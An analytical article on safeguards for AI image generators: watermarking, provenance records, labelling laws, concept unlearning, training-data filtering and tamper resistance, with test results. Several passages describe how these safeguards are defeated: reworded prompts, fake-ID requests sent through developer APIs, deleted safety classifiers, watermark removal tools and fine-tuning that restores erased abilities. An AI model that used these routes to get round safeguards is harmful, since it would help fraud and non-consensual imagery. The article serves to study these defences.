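Kim and colleagues suggest that future safeguards could be built into the editing model and block unverified users. Like the banknote check, this would depend on the toolmaker's cooperation. The tool would also need a way to check whether the person in a photograph has agreed to the edit.

People who don't want AI to imitate them could record their faces in a registry, and generators could compare every upload with it. In a large registry, even a low error rate would produce many false matches. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software wrongly matches two strangers once in a million comparisons and that ten million people have registered. Each uploaded face would then match about ten strangers on average. Reducing this to one false match per 100 uploads would require software a thousand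 times more accurate. A registry of 10,000 celebrities would reach that level without any improvement, which is a reason to expect protection for famous people first. A large registry would also require people worried about misuse of their faces to submit them to a database.

A consent check avoids the large search by comparing the upload with one person. The user takes a live selfie, and the service accepts only photographs that match it. A voice service could ask the user to read a new sentence aloud and compare that with the recording they want to clone. But the check must distinguish a live person from a deepfake, or an impostor could pass it with a deepfake of the person they want to imitate.

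Consent checks also interfere with ordinary uses. A parent who wants to change the background of a family photograph would need a selfie from everyone in it, including any babies. OpenAI's customers complained that its ban on uploading faces interfered with ordinary uses too. A service could make exceptions for small edits, but it would then have to decide which edits are harmless.

A "do not edit" instruction in a file's metadata would be simpler, because the tool would only have to read a label. It would almost never block an unlabelled picture by mistake. But the label is stored beside the picture, while the banknote watermark is part of the image, so a screenshot wouldn't include the label. The method would also depend on the honesty of whoever added the label. A politician's staff could label every press photograph to hinder satire.

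Companies have more often refused requests involving particular people. In January 2024, OpenAI said DALL-E would decline to make images of real people, including election candidates. AlgorithmWatch judged in *Image Generators Are Trying to Hide Their Biases*, after an experiment with image generators, that the industry's efforts fell far short of what was needed. Blocking names also leaves private people unprotected, as it did in Image Playground.

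### Identity documents

Image generators produce fake passports and driving licences, even though these should be much easier to protect than faces. Governments design them, each country has only a few current versions, and hardly anyone has a good reason to ask for a realistic fake.

In 2026, AI or Not, a company that sells software for detecting AI images, tried to make fake identity documents with 16 models and succeeded in 69 of 75 attempts. The fakes imitated documents from 17 countries. Biometric Update's *16 major AI image models found vulnerable to synthetic ID generation* reports that no model refused every request. Five models made documents that the company thought could deceive a human reviewer.

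The company profits from concern about fakes. Its testers also used prompts already circulating on X, so the 92 percent success rate reflects what somebody can do after looking up a prompt more than how often the models refuse a first attempt. Abrar's separate test, *We Tested Four AI Models on Fake IDs*, also found weak safeguards. Google's Gemini produced a realistic national identity card after several instructions. Grok, xAI's chatbot, complied without warning him, though it stretched the photograph and showed the cardholder with folded arms.

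In the audit, ChatGPT and another model, Recraft v4, refused to make documents for children in their consumer apps but made them through the interface for software developers. The companies could evidently recognise at least some of these requests but hadn't applied the same refusal to both routes, so this failure doesn't show that a block is technically impossible.

A convincing picture may still fail checks that AI or Not didn't run on the fakes, such as chip readers, the issuers' databases and the check digits printed on passports. A bank that reads the chip can reject a perfect picture, but a website that accepts a photograph of the card can check much less. Governments could help both by giving AI companies a free detector for identity documents, as central banks gave Adobe one for banknotes.

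### Banknotes

Some image generators draw money. The *AI Money Pictures Generator*, a commercial service, advertises pictures of "hundred-dollar-style banknotes" from more than 20 models. AI or Not's *AI-generated image of stacks of $100 bills hidden in a bed drawer* (2026) describes a picture that its detector rated 77 percent likely to be AI-made, most probably with ChatGPT. These examples don't show how often generators refuse to draw a flat, full-size note that someone could print. There seems to be no systematic test of that, and it is unclear whether central banks have taken a public position on image generators.

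A company could run the old banknote detector, the CDS, on uploads, where it should recognise a good scan of a marked note. But it would probably miss a note generated from a description, because the generator is unlikely to reproduce the fine lines that carry the watermark. To catch generated notes, the company would need a second detector that recognises the general look of money, and that detector would also block some advertisers who want a picture of cash on a table.

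Counterfeiters may have little use for such a drawing, because they can download a scan of a real note with the correct lettering and portrait. A generated image of a drawer full of cash is more useful to a fraudster who wants to look rich online and doesn't need to print it.

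## Does marking the output work better than limiting it?

Printer makers took a second hidden measure against counterfeiting. Many colour laser printers cover each page with tiny yellow dots that record which machine printed it and when. The dots don't stop anyone from printing anything. AI companies increasingly mark their output too, as Apple did when it moved from stylization to a watermark. Marking restricts honest users much less than limiting realism does, but it helps only if somebody later checks for the mark.

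### The yellow dots

In 2005, five researchers working with the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, decoded the tracking dots from Xerox's DocuColor printers. They printed the same page repeatedly on one machine, according to Tom's Hardware's *Electronic Frontier Foundation decodes printer tracking dots*. The right-hand part of the pattern stayed the same while other parts changed in small steps, as a serial number and a timestamp would.

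EFF's *DocuColor Tracking Dot Decoding Guide* explains the code. The printer repeats a grid of 15 columns and 8 rows over the whole page. The top row and the left column help to catch reading errors. Each of the other 14 columns can hold one binary number, with rows worth 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The serial number takes up to four columns, with two digits in each. A printer with the number 00654321 would produce these columns:

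| Digits | Rows with a dot | Extra dot in the top row? |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | None | Yes |
| 65 | 64 and 1 | Yes |
| 43 | 32, 8, 2 and 1 | Yes |
| 21 | 16, 4 and 1 | No |

The extra dot makes the number of dots in the column odd, and the left column does the same for the rows. If somebody misreads one dot, one row and one column will have an even number of dots, and the mistake is where they cross. Other columns hold the date and time. Like the yellow circles on banknotes, the dots are hard to see in white light but look dark under blue light.

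Computer scientists at the Technical University of Dresden later examined 1,286 pages from 141 printers by 18 manufacturers. They found four formats of the dot code, according to Sophos News (2018). TU Dresden's *Yellow dots identify printers* (2018) reports that almost all colour prints carry such dots. *Forensic Analysis and Anonymisation of Printed Documents* (Richter, Escher and colleagues, 2018) describes a free program the researchers released, which adds more dots to the page so that nobody can read the original code.

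### Catching a few people by marking everyone

The best-known investigation involving the dots concerned a leak, not counterfeit money. In 2017 the news site The Intercept published a scan of a secret American intelligence report with the dots still visible. The FBI arrested Reality Winner, a contractor, for leaking it. The Register's *German researchers defeat printers' doc-tracking dots* (2018) says the dots helped to catch her, but EFF wrote only that they could have played a role. The FBI's affidavit described other evidence. Six people had printed the report, and Winner had emailed the news site from her work computer.

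The Register also credits the dots with helping against counterfeiters. But they could have helped with only a small share of home-made notes, because the documented codes come from laser machines and most home counterfeiters used ink-jet printers. A serial number can be traced to a person only if somebody recorded who bought the printer, or if the police already have a suspect's machine.

Privacy advocates object that the dots identify everybody's documents, including letters to newspapers and political leaflets. Seth Schoen, one of the people who decoded them, pointed out that nothing in the technology limits its use to counterfeiting cases, according to Toner Cartridge Depot's *Yellow Markings Left by Color Laser Printers Decoded* (2008). *Tracking dots in printers* (2016), a history based on government documents, raises the question of how about twenty governments and an entire industry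 could build such a system without public discussion.

The objection is strong, because the printers mark every page and little public evidence shows how many counterfeiters the dots have helped catch. The banknote detector affects only people who handle pictures of banknotes, and the central banks say it doesn't track anyone. A code that identified only the printer's model would have been less intrusive but nearly useless for finding a particular counterfeiter.

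### How a detector finds an AI watermark

SynthID, Google DeepMind's watermark, works on pictures, video, sound and text. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, describe the version for pictures, which Google had by then applied to more than ten billion images and video frames. One program, the encoder, slightly changes the pixels of a finished picture. Another, the decoder, scores any picture for signs of the mark. Google trains them to make as few detection errors as possible while keeping the change small:

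d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε

Here x is the original picture, f(x) is the marked one, d measures the visible difference between them, and ε is the largest difference allowed. A larger ε makes the mark easier to detect but also easier to see.

To decide whether a score is high enough, the detector can compare it with the scores of pictures that are known to be unmarked:

p = (1 + k) / (n + 1)

Here n is the number of unmarked pictures, and k is how many of them score at least as high as the new one. If 4 out of 9,999 do, p is 5 / 10,000, or 0.05 percent. If the company accepts a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, the detector reports a watermark, because p is below that rate. The method keeps false positives to that rate as long as the comparison pictures resemble the ones people submit. The detector can also compare the score with those of marked pictures, and give no answer if the result is unclear.

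In Google's tests, a version of SynthID for outside partners detected 99.98 percent of marked pictures at a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent. The tests put the pictures through 30 common changes, such as cropping, compression and added noise. With every change at its most severe, SynthID still detected 99.72 percent, compared with 83 percent for the best competing watermark. However, Google chose the changes itself, and none was a deliberate attempt to remove the mark.

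Even a false positive rate of 0.1 percent would be high for a large website. If people uploaded a hypothetical 100 million genuine photographs a day, the detector would wrongly identify about 100,000 of them as AI-made. Such an error could discredit a genuine photograph of a crime, which is more serious than annoying a customer when Photoshop mistakes an image for a banknote.

### Signed provenance records

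A company can also attach a provenance record that states which tool made or edited a file. The company signs the record with a secret key, and anyone can use the matching public key to check that nobody has altered it. The main standard is C2PA, named after the industry coalition that develops it.

A signed metadata record can hold more detail than a watermark, and its signature is hard to forge. But Gowal and colleagues note that people often strip such metadata by accident, and that it is trivial to remove on purpose. A missing record doesn't make a picture suspicious, because most genuine photographs don't have one either.

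Companies therefore use both methods. OpenAI has a public page that checks uploaded pictures and sound files for C2PA records and SynthID watermarks. Google opened its own detector worldwide on 7 October 2026, according to *Google SynthID Detector Verifies OpenAI and Nvidia Content* (Voss, 2026). The detector recognises only media marked by Google and its partners, so a negative result doesn't mean a picture is genuine.

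### Ordinary editing and deliberate removal

AI editing is a harder test than cropping or compression, because the editor may redraw much of the picture. Lee and Cho (2026), in *Latent Watermarks under Generative Editing*, tested eight research watermarks, but not SynthID, with five AI editors. They asked for ordinary edits, such as a new background or a different object, and didn't try to remove the marks. They then applied seven further changes, such as blurring and JPEG compression, one at a time. The detectors' target false-positive rate was 1 percent, ten times the rate in Google's test.

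| Watermark | Detected after one AI edit | Average after one further change |
|---|---|---|
| Tree-Ring | 63–80% | 36–47% |
| PRC | 99–100% | 80–93% |
| ZoDiac | 99–100% | 82–91% |
| HSTR | 100% | 93–97% |
| HSQR, TAG, T2S and GS | 100% | 99–100% |

The ranges cover the five editors. In a separate test with five edits in a row, detection of Tree-Ring fell from 98 percent to 6 percent, while five of the other watermarks were still detected 100 percent of the time. A good watermark can therefore survive a lot of ordinary editing.

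Tools for deliberately removing watermarks generally make small changes to a picture, or partly regenerate it, until the detector's score falls, while trying to keep the picture looking the same. *Sequential Semantic-Non-Semantic Watermarking* (2026) reports that one such tool, UnMarker, substantially reduced detection of both main types of watermark, those in fine detail and those in the picture's broader structure.

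SynthID is vulnerable too. *MarkNull* (2026) reports a test on 20 pictures from one of Google's generators, in which the watermark withstood a weak removal attempt but failed against stronger ones. The sample is too small to give a reliable failure rate, but it shows that removal is possible. Gowal and colleagues had already written that perfect security was impossible and that they aimed to make attacks difficult and expensive, which is also a form of friction.

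Forging a watermark may be as damaging as removing one. Somebody who can copy a watermark onto a genuine photograph can make it look AI-generated, which would help a politician dismiss real evidence. The review *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) cites an audit of watermarks for one type of image generator, in which a single marked picture could be enough to let someone remove or imitate the watermark. To guard against forgery, a company can keep a compact fingerprint of every picture it generates, and recognize a picture as its own only if it has the watermark and matches a stored fingerprint. But the company then has to store information about everything its customers make, and false matches become more common as the collection grows.

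Text is much harder to mark than pictures because a short passage has far fewer places to hide a signal. OpenAI's text watermark identified about 80 percent of passages of 200 tokens (words or parts of words) at a target false-positive rate of 1 percent. Changing a quarter of the words reduced that to 17 percent (Rijo 2026, *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*).

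### Marks on open-weight models

If a company runs the generator on its own servers, customers receive only marked pictures, and anyone who wants an unmarked one has to remove the mark. The user of an open-weight model can usually prevent the mark from being added. SynthID adds its mark after the generator has finished, and anyone who runs a model with such a step on their own computer can delete the step, just as Stable Diffusion's users disabled its safety classifier. Publishing the encoder or decoder also makes attacks easier, because people can study it and test their attempts without limit.

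Researchers have tried to solve this by training the mark into the weights. One method, Stable Signature, fine-tunes the part of the model that produces the final pixels, so that every picture carries the mark and there is no separate step to delete. But further fine-tuning can undo this. *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025), a survey, describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a generator with a new watermark and overwrote the old one.

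A mark in the weights is still worthwhile. Many people use a model exactly as they downloaded it, and their pictures would carry the mark. Removing it would take more skill than deleting a line from a program. But once one person had removed it, they could publish the unmarked version for everyone else.

### Labelling laws

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required companies that provide generative AI to mark synthetic pictures, video, sound and text in a form that software can detect. The EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, gave companies until 2 December to comply for systems already on the market. Companies that don't comply can now be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026).

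The law requires marking techniques to be robust only as far as is technically feasible, so marks don't have to be impossible to remove. A voluntary code of practice gives companies a recognised way to comply. The code calls for at least two layers of marking where necessary, and for companies to open their detectors to users, authorities, researchers and the media, according to Jones Day's *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling* (2026). The European Commission reports that about 190 organisations had signed by the end of July. The code's first draft suggested building marks into the weights of open models, according to JD Supra's *EU AI Act*.

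Organisations that publish deepfakes have a separate duty to label them visibly. The Act defines a deepfake as material that resembles real people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. An obvious cartoon of a politician therefore needs the hidden mark but not the visible label. The labelling duty also does not apply to people who use AI for purely personal purposes, who would include many harassers.

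The EU deals with sexual images by banning certain AI systems rather than relying on marking. Since 2 December it has banned systems made for producing "realistic" intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that can foreseeably produce such images and lack adequate safeguards. Like the American and English laws on non-consensual intimate images, the ban does not cover images that are clearly drawings.

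China's labelling rules took effect on 1 September 2025. They require a visible or audible label on AI-generated material that could mislead the public, and a hidden one in the file's metadata. Online platforms must check for the hidden label and tell viewers what they find. Users can ask for a copy without the visible label if they accept responsibility for labelling it. The provider must keep a record of the request for at least six months.

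California's AI Transparency Act covers generators with more than a million monthly users. Its main duties began on 2 August 2026, under an October 2025 amendment. Providers must put a hidden mark in pictures, video and sound, offer users a visible label, and supply a free detector. From January 2027, large platforms must show people the provenance information they find, and sites that host AI models may not knowingly offer generators that don't add marks. The rule for hosting sites could reduce the supply of unmarked open-weight models, but it doesn't affect copies that people already have.

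### Marking and limiting compared

Marking is the better choice for most products because honest users can still make realistic pictures. But it is a poor substitute for a limit when the harm happens before anyone checks for the mark.

| | Watermark or provenance record | Stylization |
|---|---|---|
| Honest users | Keep realistic pictures but may lose some privacy | Lose realistic pictures |
| Determined misusers | Remove the mark or use an unmarked tool | Use an unrestricted tool |
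| Victims and investigators | Can show that a marked picture is fake, and perhaps trace it | Can see that the picture is fake but not who made it |
| Recipients | Need software to check | Need only a glance in most cases |

Watermarks hardly affect picture quality. Google asked outside raters to look for visible flaws in pictures with and without a watermark, and SynthID added the fewest flaws of the eight methods tested. A company therefore has little commercial reason to drop the watermark, but limits on realism can conflict with what customers want, as they did at Apple and OpenAI.

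The risk to privacy depends on what the mark contains. The version of SynthID that Google tested can carry 136 bits, more than the 98 available in the DocuColor code. Gowal and colleagues discuss using this space to distinguish between AI models and between companies that use the service. It could also hold a customer's account number, and the objection to the yellow dots would then apply to every picture. A mark that means only "AI made this" avoids that problem but gives the police much less information.

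Neither marking output nor stylizing it does much against a misuser who switches to a different generator. Within a single product, stylization prevents more misuse, because someone who removes the mark from a marked image has a lifelike fake, while a stylized generator produces only a cartoon. A traceable mark may still deter casual misusers, who might not know how to remove it or might worry that they had failed.

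Victims benefit from a mark mainly when they need to prove that something is fake. A teacher accused because of a generated photograph could show an employer the detector's result. But if the photograph came from a generator that doesn't mark its output, a negative result might even make the accusation look more credible. A mark also wouldn't spare someone the humiliation of a generated sexual image.

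The greatest weakness of marking is that somebody has to check for the mark, and few people check even banknotes. Voss reports that Google's detection service handles more than a million requests a day. At that rate, a year of requests would cover less than 4 percent of the ten billion images and frames that Google had marked by October 2025.

Websites could solve much of this by checking every upload and showing the result automatically. Gowal and colleagues expect detectors to run far more often than encoders for this reason. A fraudulent phone call leaves less time to check. A robotic voice would warn the listener at once, but a watermark in a cloned voice would help only if the phone or the network checked for it during the call.

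## Does a limit survive once a model's weights are public?

Fine-tuning can remove a watermark from an open-weight model, and it can undo a limit on what the model draws in much the same way. Researchers have not yet found a safeguard that reliably stops someone willing to retrain the model. But while some safeguards can be removed with a small edit to a program, removing others requires a collection of pictures, a graphics processor (GPU) and some skill.

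### Filters and unlearning

A separate filter offers the least protection. Users could delete Stable Diffusion's safety classifier, and Kamachee and colleagues add that people could also get past it by rewording their requests.

In unlearning, the developer changes the model's weights to remove a chosen concept, such as a church or the style of Van Gogh, so there is no separate step to delete. This is far cheaper than training a new model without the concept. But it is hard to tell whether the model has lost the ability to generate the concept or whether that ability is only harder to reach.

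*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways unlearning can work. In avoidance, the model produces something else when asked for the concept, but most of what it learned is still in the weights. In destruction, the model becomes unlikely to produce pictures of the concept whatever the request. The researchers applied seven unlearning methods to Stable Diffusion, for ten kinds of object and three art styles. They then ran an automated search for other inputs that would bring the concept back, and used image classifiers to judge the results.

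| Unlearning method | Concept appears when requested by name | Concept appears after a search for other inputs | Unrelated concepts drawn recognisably |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4% | 71% | 75% |
| ESD-x | 4% | 66% | 71% |
| RECE | 4% | 58% | 72% |
| ESD-u | 1% | 32% | 70% |
| STEREO | 0% | 6% | 53% |
| Task Vector | 2% | 6% | 60% |
| Gradient ascent | 1% | 1% | 52% |

All seven methods appear to work when someone simply asks for the concept. But with UCE, the search brought the concept back in 71 percent of the pictures. Gradient ascent, which trains the model to do badly on the concept, removed it almost completely but also damaged the model's other abilities. The makers of image editors faced a similar choice, and they preferred a banknote detector that missed some notes to one that annoyed customers. A developer who wants people to use a model has a reason to choose the method that damages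 it less.

Even a thorough method for erasing concepts, such as STEREO, can fail a different test. Lu and colleagues had the original model do the first fifth of the work on a picture and the altered model finish it, and the erased concepts came back 21 percent of the time.

Erased material can also return without anyone trying to recover it. Image generators start each picture from random noise, so the same request gives different results. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) warns that a request that seems safe in a first test may produce the erased concept from another ordinary sample of noise. A developer who checks only a few pictures per request could easily miss this.

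Ordinary fine-tuning causes a similar problem. *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) cites George and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning on unrelated concepts revived erased ones under every unlearning method they examined. Someone teaching a model to draw their dog could therefore unintentionally bring back a concept the developer had removed.

Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) offer a possible explanation in *Erased but Recoverable*. Fine-tuning leaves some parts of a model almost unchanged, and in a model altered to erase a concept, those parts tend to drift back towards their original behaviour. The team's method, SHACE, makes the erasing changes in other parts of the model, and they report that concepts then returned less readily after several kinds of fine-tuning. They designed it for users who fine-tune a model on something else, and stopping someone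 who sets out to restore the concept is harder.

### Three generations of Stable Diffusion

Data filtering goes further than unlearning because it leaves no hidden memory of the missing pictures to recover. Stable Diffusion is the best-known example. Stability AI trained version 1 on loosely filtered pictures from the web, including pornography. It removed adult material from the training data for version 2, which it released in November 2022.

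For each generation, Kamachee and colleagues counted the variants (modified models) that users had published on Civitai, the main sharing site. The last column of the table follows from the other two.

| Generation | Sexual variants | Ratio of sexual to other variants | Other variants, approximately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 (2022) | 37,075 | 0.49 | 76,000 |
| Version 2 (2022) | 186 | 0.20 | 930 |
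| SDXL (2023) | 19,015 | 0.69 | 28,000 |

The gap was even wider for sexual pictures, where searches returned 128 results for version 2, more than 179,000 for version 1 and at least 300,000 for SDXL.

Between versions 1 and 2, the number of sexual variants fell about 200-fold, but their ratio to other variants fell only about 2.5-fold. Most of the drop in number came from users staying with version 1 and making far fewer variants of any kind from version 2. At version 1's ratio, version 2 would have had about 460 sexual variants instead of 186.

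The ratio probably understates the effect of filtering, since some people stayed with version 1 because version 2 was useless for sexual pictures. They could do so only because Stability AI could not recall the older weights. Users also complained that version 2 was poor at celebrities and artists' styles, so people with no interest in pornography had a reason to avoid it too. Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge that changes in the model's design and users' preferences may have contributed. The figures also do not measure the number of victims, because many sexual variants may not depict real people.

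Users complained loudly. One wrote on Reddit that version 2 was "abandoned because it can not generate any NSFW [not safe for work] content". SDXL followed in July 2023, and its ratio of sexual to other variants was the highest of the three. Kamachee and colleagues infer that Stability AI had gone back to training on sexual material. The company does not say in its technical report on SDXL how it handled such material, so the inference rests on the timing and on what users made with the model.

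Outsiders also learn little from a developer's statement that it filtered its training data. Alibaba reported in a single sentence that it had filtered inappropriate content from the training data of its Wan 2.1 video model, which nevertheless became popular for making sexual videos. The filter may have missed a lot, or users may have trained the ability back in. Kamachee and colleagues wrote to the developers of ten popular open video models, including Alibaba, and got one brief reply. None of the developers had reported testing whether fine-tuning would make their model produce sexual material.

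### What filtering removes, and what it costs to put back

*No Safe Dose* (Friedrich, Helff and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory experiment in which users could not switch to an older model. The researchers trained the same image model several times, each time with a different share of unsafe pictures in its training data. "Unsafe" covered nudity, sexual content, violence, hate, weapons and several other categories. They then gave each model 10,000 requests, 9,000 of them meant to provoke unsafe pictures.

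When 9.6 percent of the training pictures were unsafe, so were 26.4 percent of the pictures the model made. Removing all the unsafe pictures that the team's software had found lowered that figure only to 16.6 percent. A stricter filter, which discarded any picture that even one of four automatic judges flagged, lowered it to 13.6 percent. The team attributes the remaining unsafe pictures to the model's ability to combine harmless things into an unsafe scene. Filtering had no measurable effect on picture quality, though. It worked best against nudity and sexual content, so the overall figures probably understate its value against NCII.

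Much of the benefit disappeared when Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned the models on a small collection of attractive pictures, all of which the judges had rated safe. The share of the cleanest model's outputs that were unsafe rose from 16.6 to 25.3 percent. That model still did better than the others after the same fine-tuning, but the fine-tuning was not meant to make it less safe.

The most thorough test of a deliberate attempt is *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025). Child-safety groups recommend removing pictures of children from any training data that includes adult sexual material, because a model can combine the two. The team could not legally or ethically test this with abuse images, so they used a harmless substitute, a child wearing glasses.

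They first compared more than 20 automatic ways of finding pictures of children. The best one found 94 percent of them in a test set but also flagged 35 percent of the pictures without children. In a collection of billions of pictures, such a detector would miss millions that show children. Filtering the larger of the team's two collections, with 34 million pictures, took eight high-end GPUs nine days. It removed 27 percent of the pictures, although only about 12 percent showed children, and still left an estimated 519,000 pictures of children.

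The team measured the protection by how many attempts somebody would need for a 95 percent chance of at least one success. If each attempt succeeds with probability r, that is the smallest n for which:

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ ≥ 0.95

The filtered models needed at most 12 attempts, so at least 22 percent of single attempts succeeded. The team then fine-tuned them for 16 minutes on one GPU, using 1,000 pictures of the kind that had been filtered out. After that, they needed at most one more attempt than the unfiltered models.

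A perfect filter would not have changed the outcome much. To simulate one, Creţu and colleagues chose a Pokémon character called Sprigatito, which appeared in November 2022, after Stability AI had trained the version of Stable Diffusion they used. None of the prompts they tried produced the character. After they fine-tuned the model on 200 pictures from a web search, 87 of 100 test pictures showed Sprigatito wearing glasses.

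They conclude that filtering gives "no protection to open-weight models". That is fair by their own standard, which is that restoring an ability should take about as much effort as training a model from scratch. Training the first version of Stable Diffusion took tens of thousands of GPU-hours, far more than sixteen minutes. But "no protection" goes too far, because filtering still limits people who only download a model and type requests. They have to wait until somebody with more skill publishes a variant with the ability restored, and hardly anybody did that for version 2 of Stable Diffusion.

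### Training a model to resist retraining

The most ambitious safeguards are meant to make the fine-tuning itself fail, an approach researchers call tamper resistance or immunization. *GIFT* (Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues, 2025) alternates between training that keeps the model good at harmless pictures and training that increases its errors on the forbidden material. The second kind also turns the internal signals that this material produces into noise, so that later fine-tuning has less to build on.

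Researchers tried to teach several protected models the style of Van Gogh by fine-tuning them on 20 example pictures, which means making many small adjustments to the weights, called steps. A model that had unlearned the style through an older method relearned it within 100 steps. A model protected with GIFT resisted relearning for about 600 steps, after which it could produce something close to the examples but couldn't draw a new subject, such as a cat, in the same style. An earlier tamper-resistant method, IMMA, blocked the style throughout but badly damaged the model's other abilities.

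GIFT resisted fine-tuning on sexual images for 2,500 steps, the longest test that Abdalla and colleagues ran. At the pace of Creţu and colleagues' fine-tuning, that many steps would take about eight minutes, though this is only a rough guide because steps are not exactly comparable between programs. The test used about 20 pictures and protected against one concept at a time. A determined person could collect more pictures and train for longer. Abdalla and colleagues say that GIFT does not guarantee immunity.

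Many of these methods rehearse against a simulated attacker, and a real one may behave differently. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, tested how much this matters for four methods, three of which work on image generators. They used a standard score:

protection = 100 × (U₀ − U₁) / U₀

Here U₀ measures how closely an unprotected model can imitate an artist after fine-tuning, and U₁ measures the same for the protected model. A score of 0 means the protection made no difference, and a negative score means the protected model learned the style better than the unprotected one. The table gives averages over several artists.

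| Method | Fine-tuning as the developers expected | Fine-tuning that differed | What differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMMA | 20 | 6 | Training material |
| CLAMP | 30 | 16 | Training material |
| MIMA | 21 | −5 | An ordinary training setting |

Even under the expected conditions, the protected models' imitations were only 20 to 30 percent less close to the originals. Under other conditions, much of that protection disappeared, and MIMA's disappeared entirely. The team also prepared IMMA for several differently worded descriptions of the training pictures, but other descriptions still weakened it.

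*Patronus* (2025) reports a better result, with a defence that withstood a range of fine-tuning settings, including some its developers had not prepared it for. Li, Wang and colleagues did not test Patronus or GIFT, so either may hold up better than the four methods they examined. But developers can test only the attacks they think of, and a slightly different fine-tuning program was probably enough to weaken Glaze, the artists' tool. Until independent teams have tried to break Patronus and GIFT, a developer should not rely on them to keep a dangerous ability out of a public model.

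### Can a developer withhold realism itself?

None of these teams tried to withhold photorealism, and it is unclear whether anyone else has. The nearest evidence, from the tests on art styles, is discouraging. If 20 pictures can restore Van Gogh's style soon after a developer has erased it from a model, a few photographs might restore photorealism to a model that has had it removed.

Realism may be harder to withhold than a single subject, because photographs that could restore it are everywhere. Someone restoring a model's ability to make sexual images has to collect sexual images, which a sharing site or fine-tuning service can recognise, but they could restore realism with holiday photos. An estate agent who fine-tunes a model on photographs of kitchens would be doing the same thing for an innocent reason.

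That overlap also complicates tamper resistance, which needs a boundary between what users may and may not teach the model. Abdalla and colleagues warn that GIFT can degrade safe pictures that share visual features with forbidden ones. If the forbidden feature were photographic realism, GIFT would have to resist almost any fine-tuning on photographs.

Realism might even come back by accident. Friedrich and colleagues suspect that unsafe output rose because their safe, attractive pictures made the models more capable and more realistic. They also found that the unsafe share of output rose by about six percentage points a year across 17 open-weight models released between October 2022 and early 2026. Growing realism is one of several explanations they consider.

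A limit may be more likely to survive in a model that has never learned from any photographs, because photorealism is much broader than one painter's style. Such a model would have learned what a cartoon hand looks like but not how skin creases at the knuckles or how light falls through a window, and it would have similar gaps for thousands of other subjects. A side effect in Creţu and colleagues' experiment suggests that realism doesn't transfer completely from one subject to another. After they removed pictures of children from a collection of faces, the model more often drew women as paintings or in other artificial styles, even though many photographs of women remained.

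Restoring realism for every subject might therefore take far more than 200 pictures, but few misusers need every subject. A fraudster may want only a believable portrait, and a person who makes NCII wants images of one particular woman. People also find portraits the hardest to judge as real or fake, so portraits would probably be the first pictures to become convincing again.

A developer would have to give up a lot for this uncertain protection. Removing all photographs from a web collection would discard a large part of it, and a detector as good as the best one for detecting children would still miss 6 percent of them. Developers also tend to reuse ready-made components, as Creţu and colleagues did for reading the request and compressing pictures. Those components were probably trained on photographs, so a strict developer would need to train new ones. Version 2 of Stable Diffusion lost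 most of its potential users after its developer applied a much narrower filter.

A direct test would be simple but expensive. A team could train a model only on drawings, give it to testers with ordinary equipment, and record how many photographs and hours the testers needed before other people mistook the model's pictures for real photographs. Existing evidence suggests that portraits would pass as real within hours and that crowded scenes would take longer.

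## Do limits still reduce misuse when unrestricted models exist?

Kamachee and colleagues argue that a company's limits on its own generator can still reduce misuse when unrestricted ones are free to download. Many of the people who make non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), they say, are teenagers with little technical skill, so an obstacle that an expert would get round in minutes can still stop them. They are answering what they call the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument, which holds that such limits seem to annoy honest customers and protect nobody, because a person who wants a lifelike fake needs only one generator that will make it.

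The disagreement comes down to how many people give up. Let m be the share of would-be misusers who would use a particular product if it had no limit. Let g be the share of those people who give up when they meet the limit, instead of finding another tool. If everyone would make about the same number of fakes, the limit prevents this share of all misuse:

m × g

The futility argument is that almost no would-be misusers give up when a model refuses them. The friction reply is that a substantial share do, at least among casual offenders. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 percent of would-be misusers would turn to a popular chatbot and a third of them would give up if it refused. The limit would then prevent 20 percent of misuse. The same limit in an obscure app that attracts 1 percent of misusers would prevent a third of 1 percent.

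Lack of skill is less of a barrier than it seems, though, because unskilled people don't have to run a model themselves. One competent programmer can build a nudifier app on an open-weight model, and thousands of other people can then use it. Kamachee and colleagues cite a count of 34 such providers whose websites drew more than 24 million unique visitors in September 2023.

But an app is easier to obstruct than a file on somebody's computer, because it has to attract visitors and usually takes payments. Indicator reports that of the ten leading nudifiers in its sample, five used services from Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, and six let visitors log in with a Google account. Such companies can make these apps harder to run or use even after a model's developer has lost control of the weights.

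### What one more unrestricted model adds

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test for arguments of this kind, based on marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds beyond what people can already do with closed models or older technology. An analyst first describes who would misuse the model and how, then sets out the risk and the defences that exist without it. The analyst next looks for evidence of what the model adds, judges how easily society could defend against the added risk, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six left out part of this analysis.

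They applied the test to two kinds of misuse. For software that automatically finds security flaws, they judged the marginal risk of open-weight models to be low in early 2024, because attackers already had such software and defenders could use AI too. For NCII they judged it considerable. People had long made sexual fakes with Photoshop, and by 2020 users of a single automated service had made more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. But open-weight models could learn a particular person's appearance, and once somebody had published the resulting model, people without expertise could use it.

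Kapoor and colleagues compared open-weight models as a group with the world before those models existed. A developer who releases another one now can instead compare it with the unrestricted models people already have. By that standard, one more photorealistic image generator without safeguards may add very little to NCII. This is the strongest case for the argument that limits are futile.

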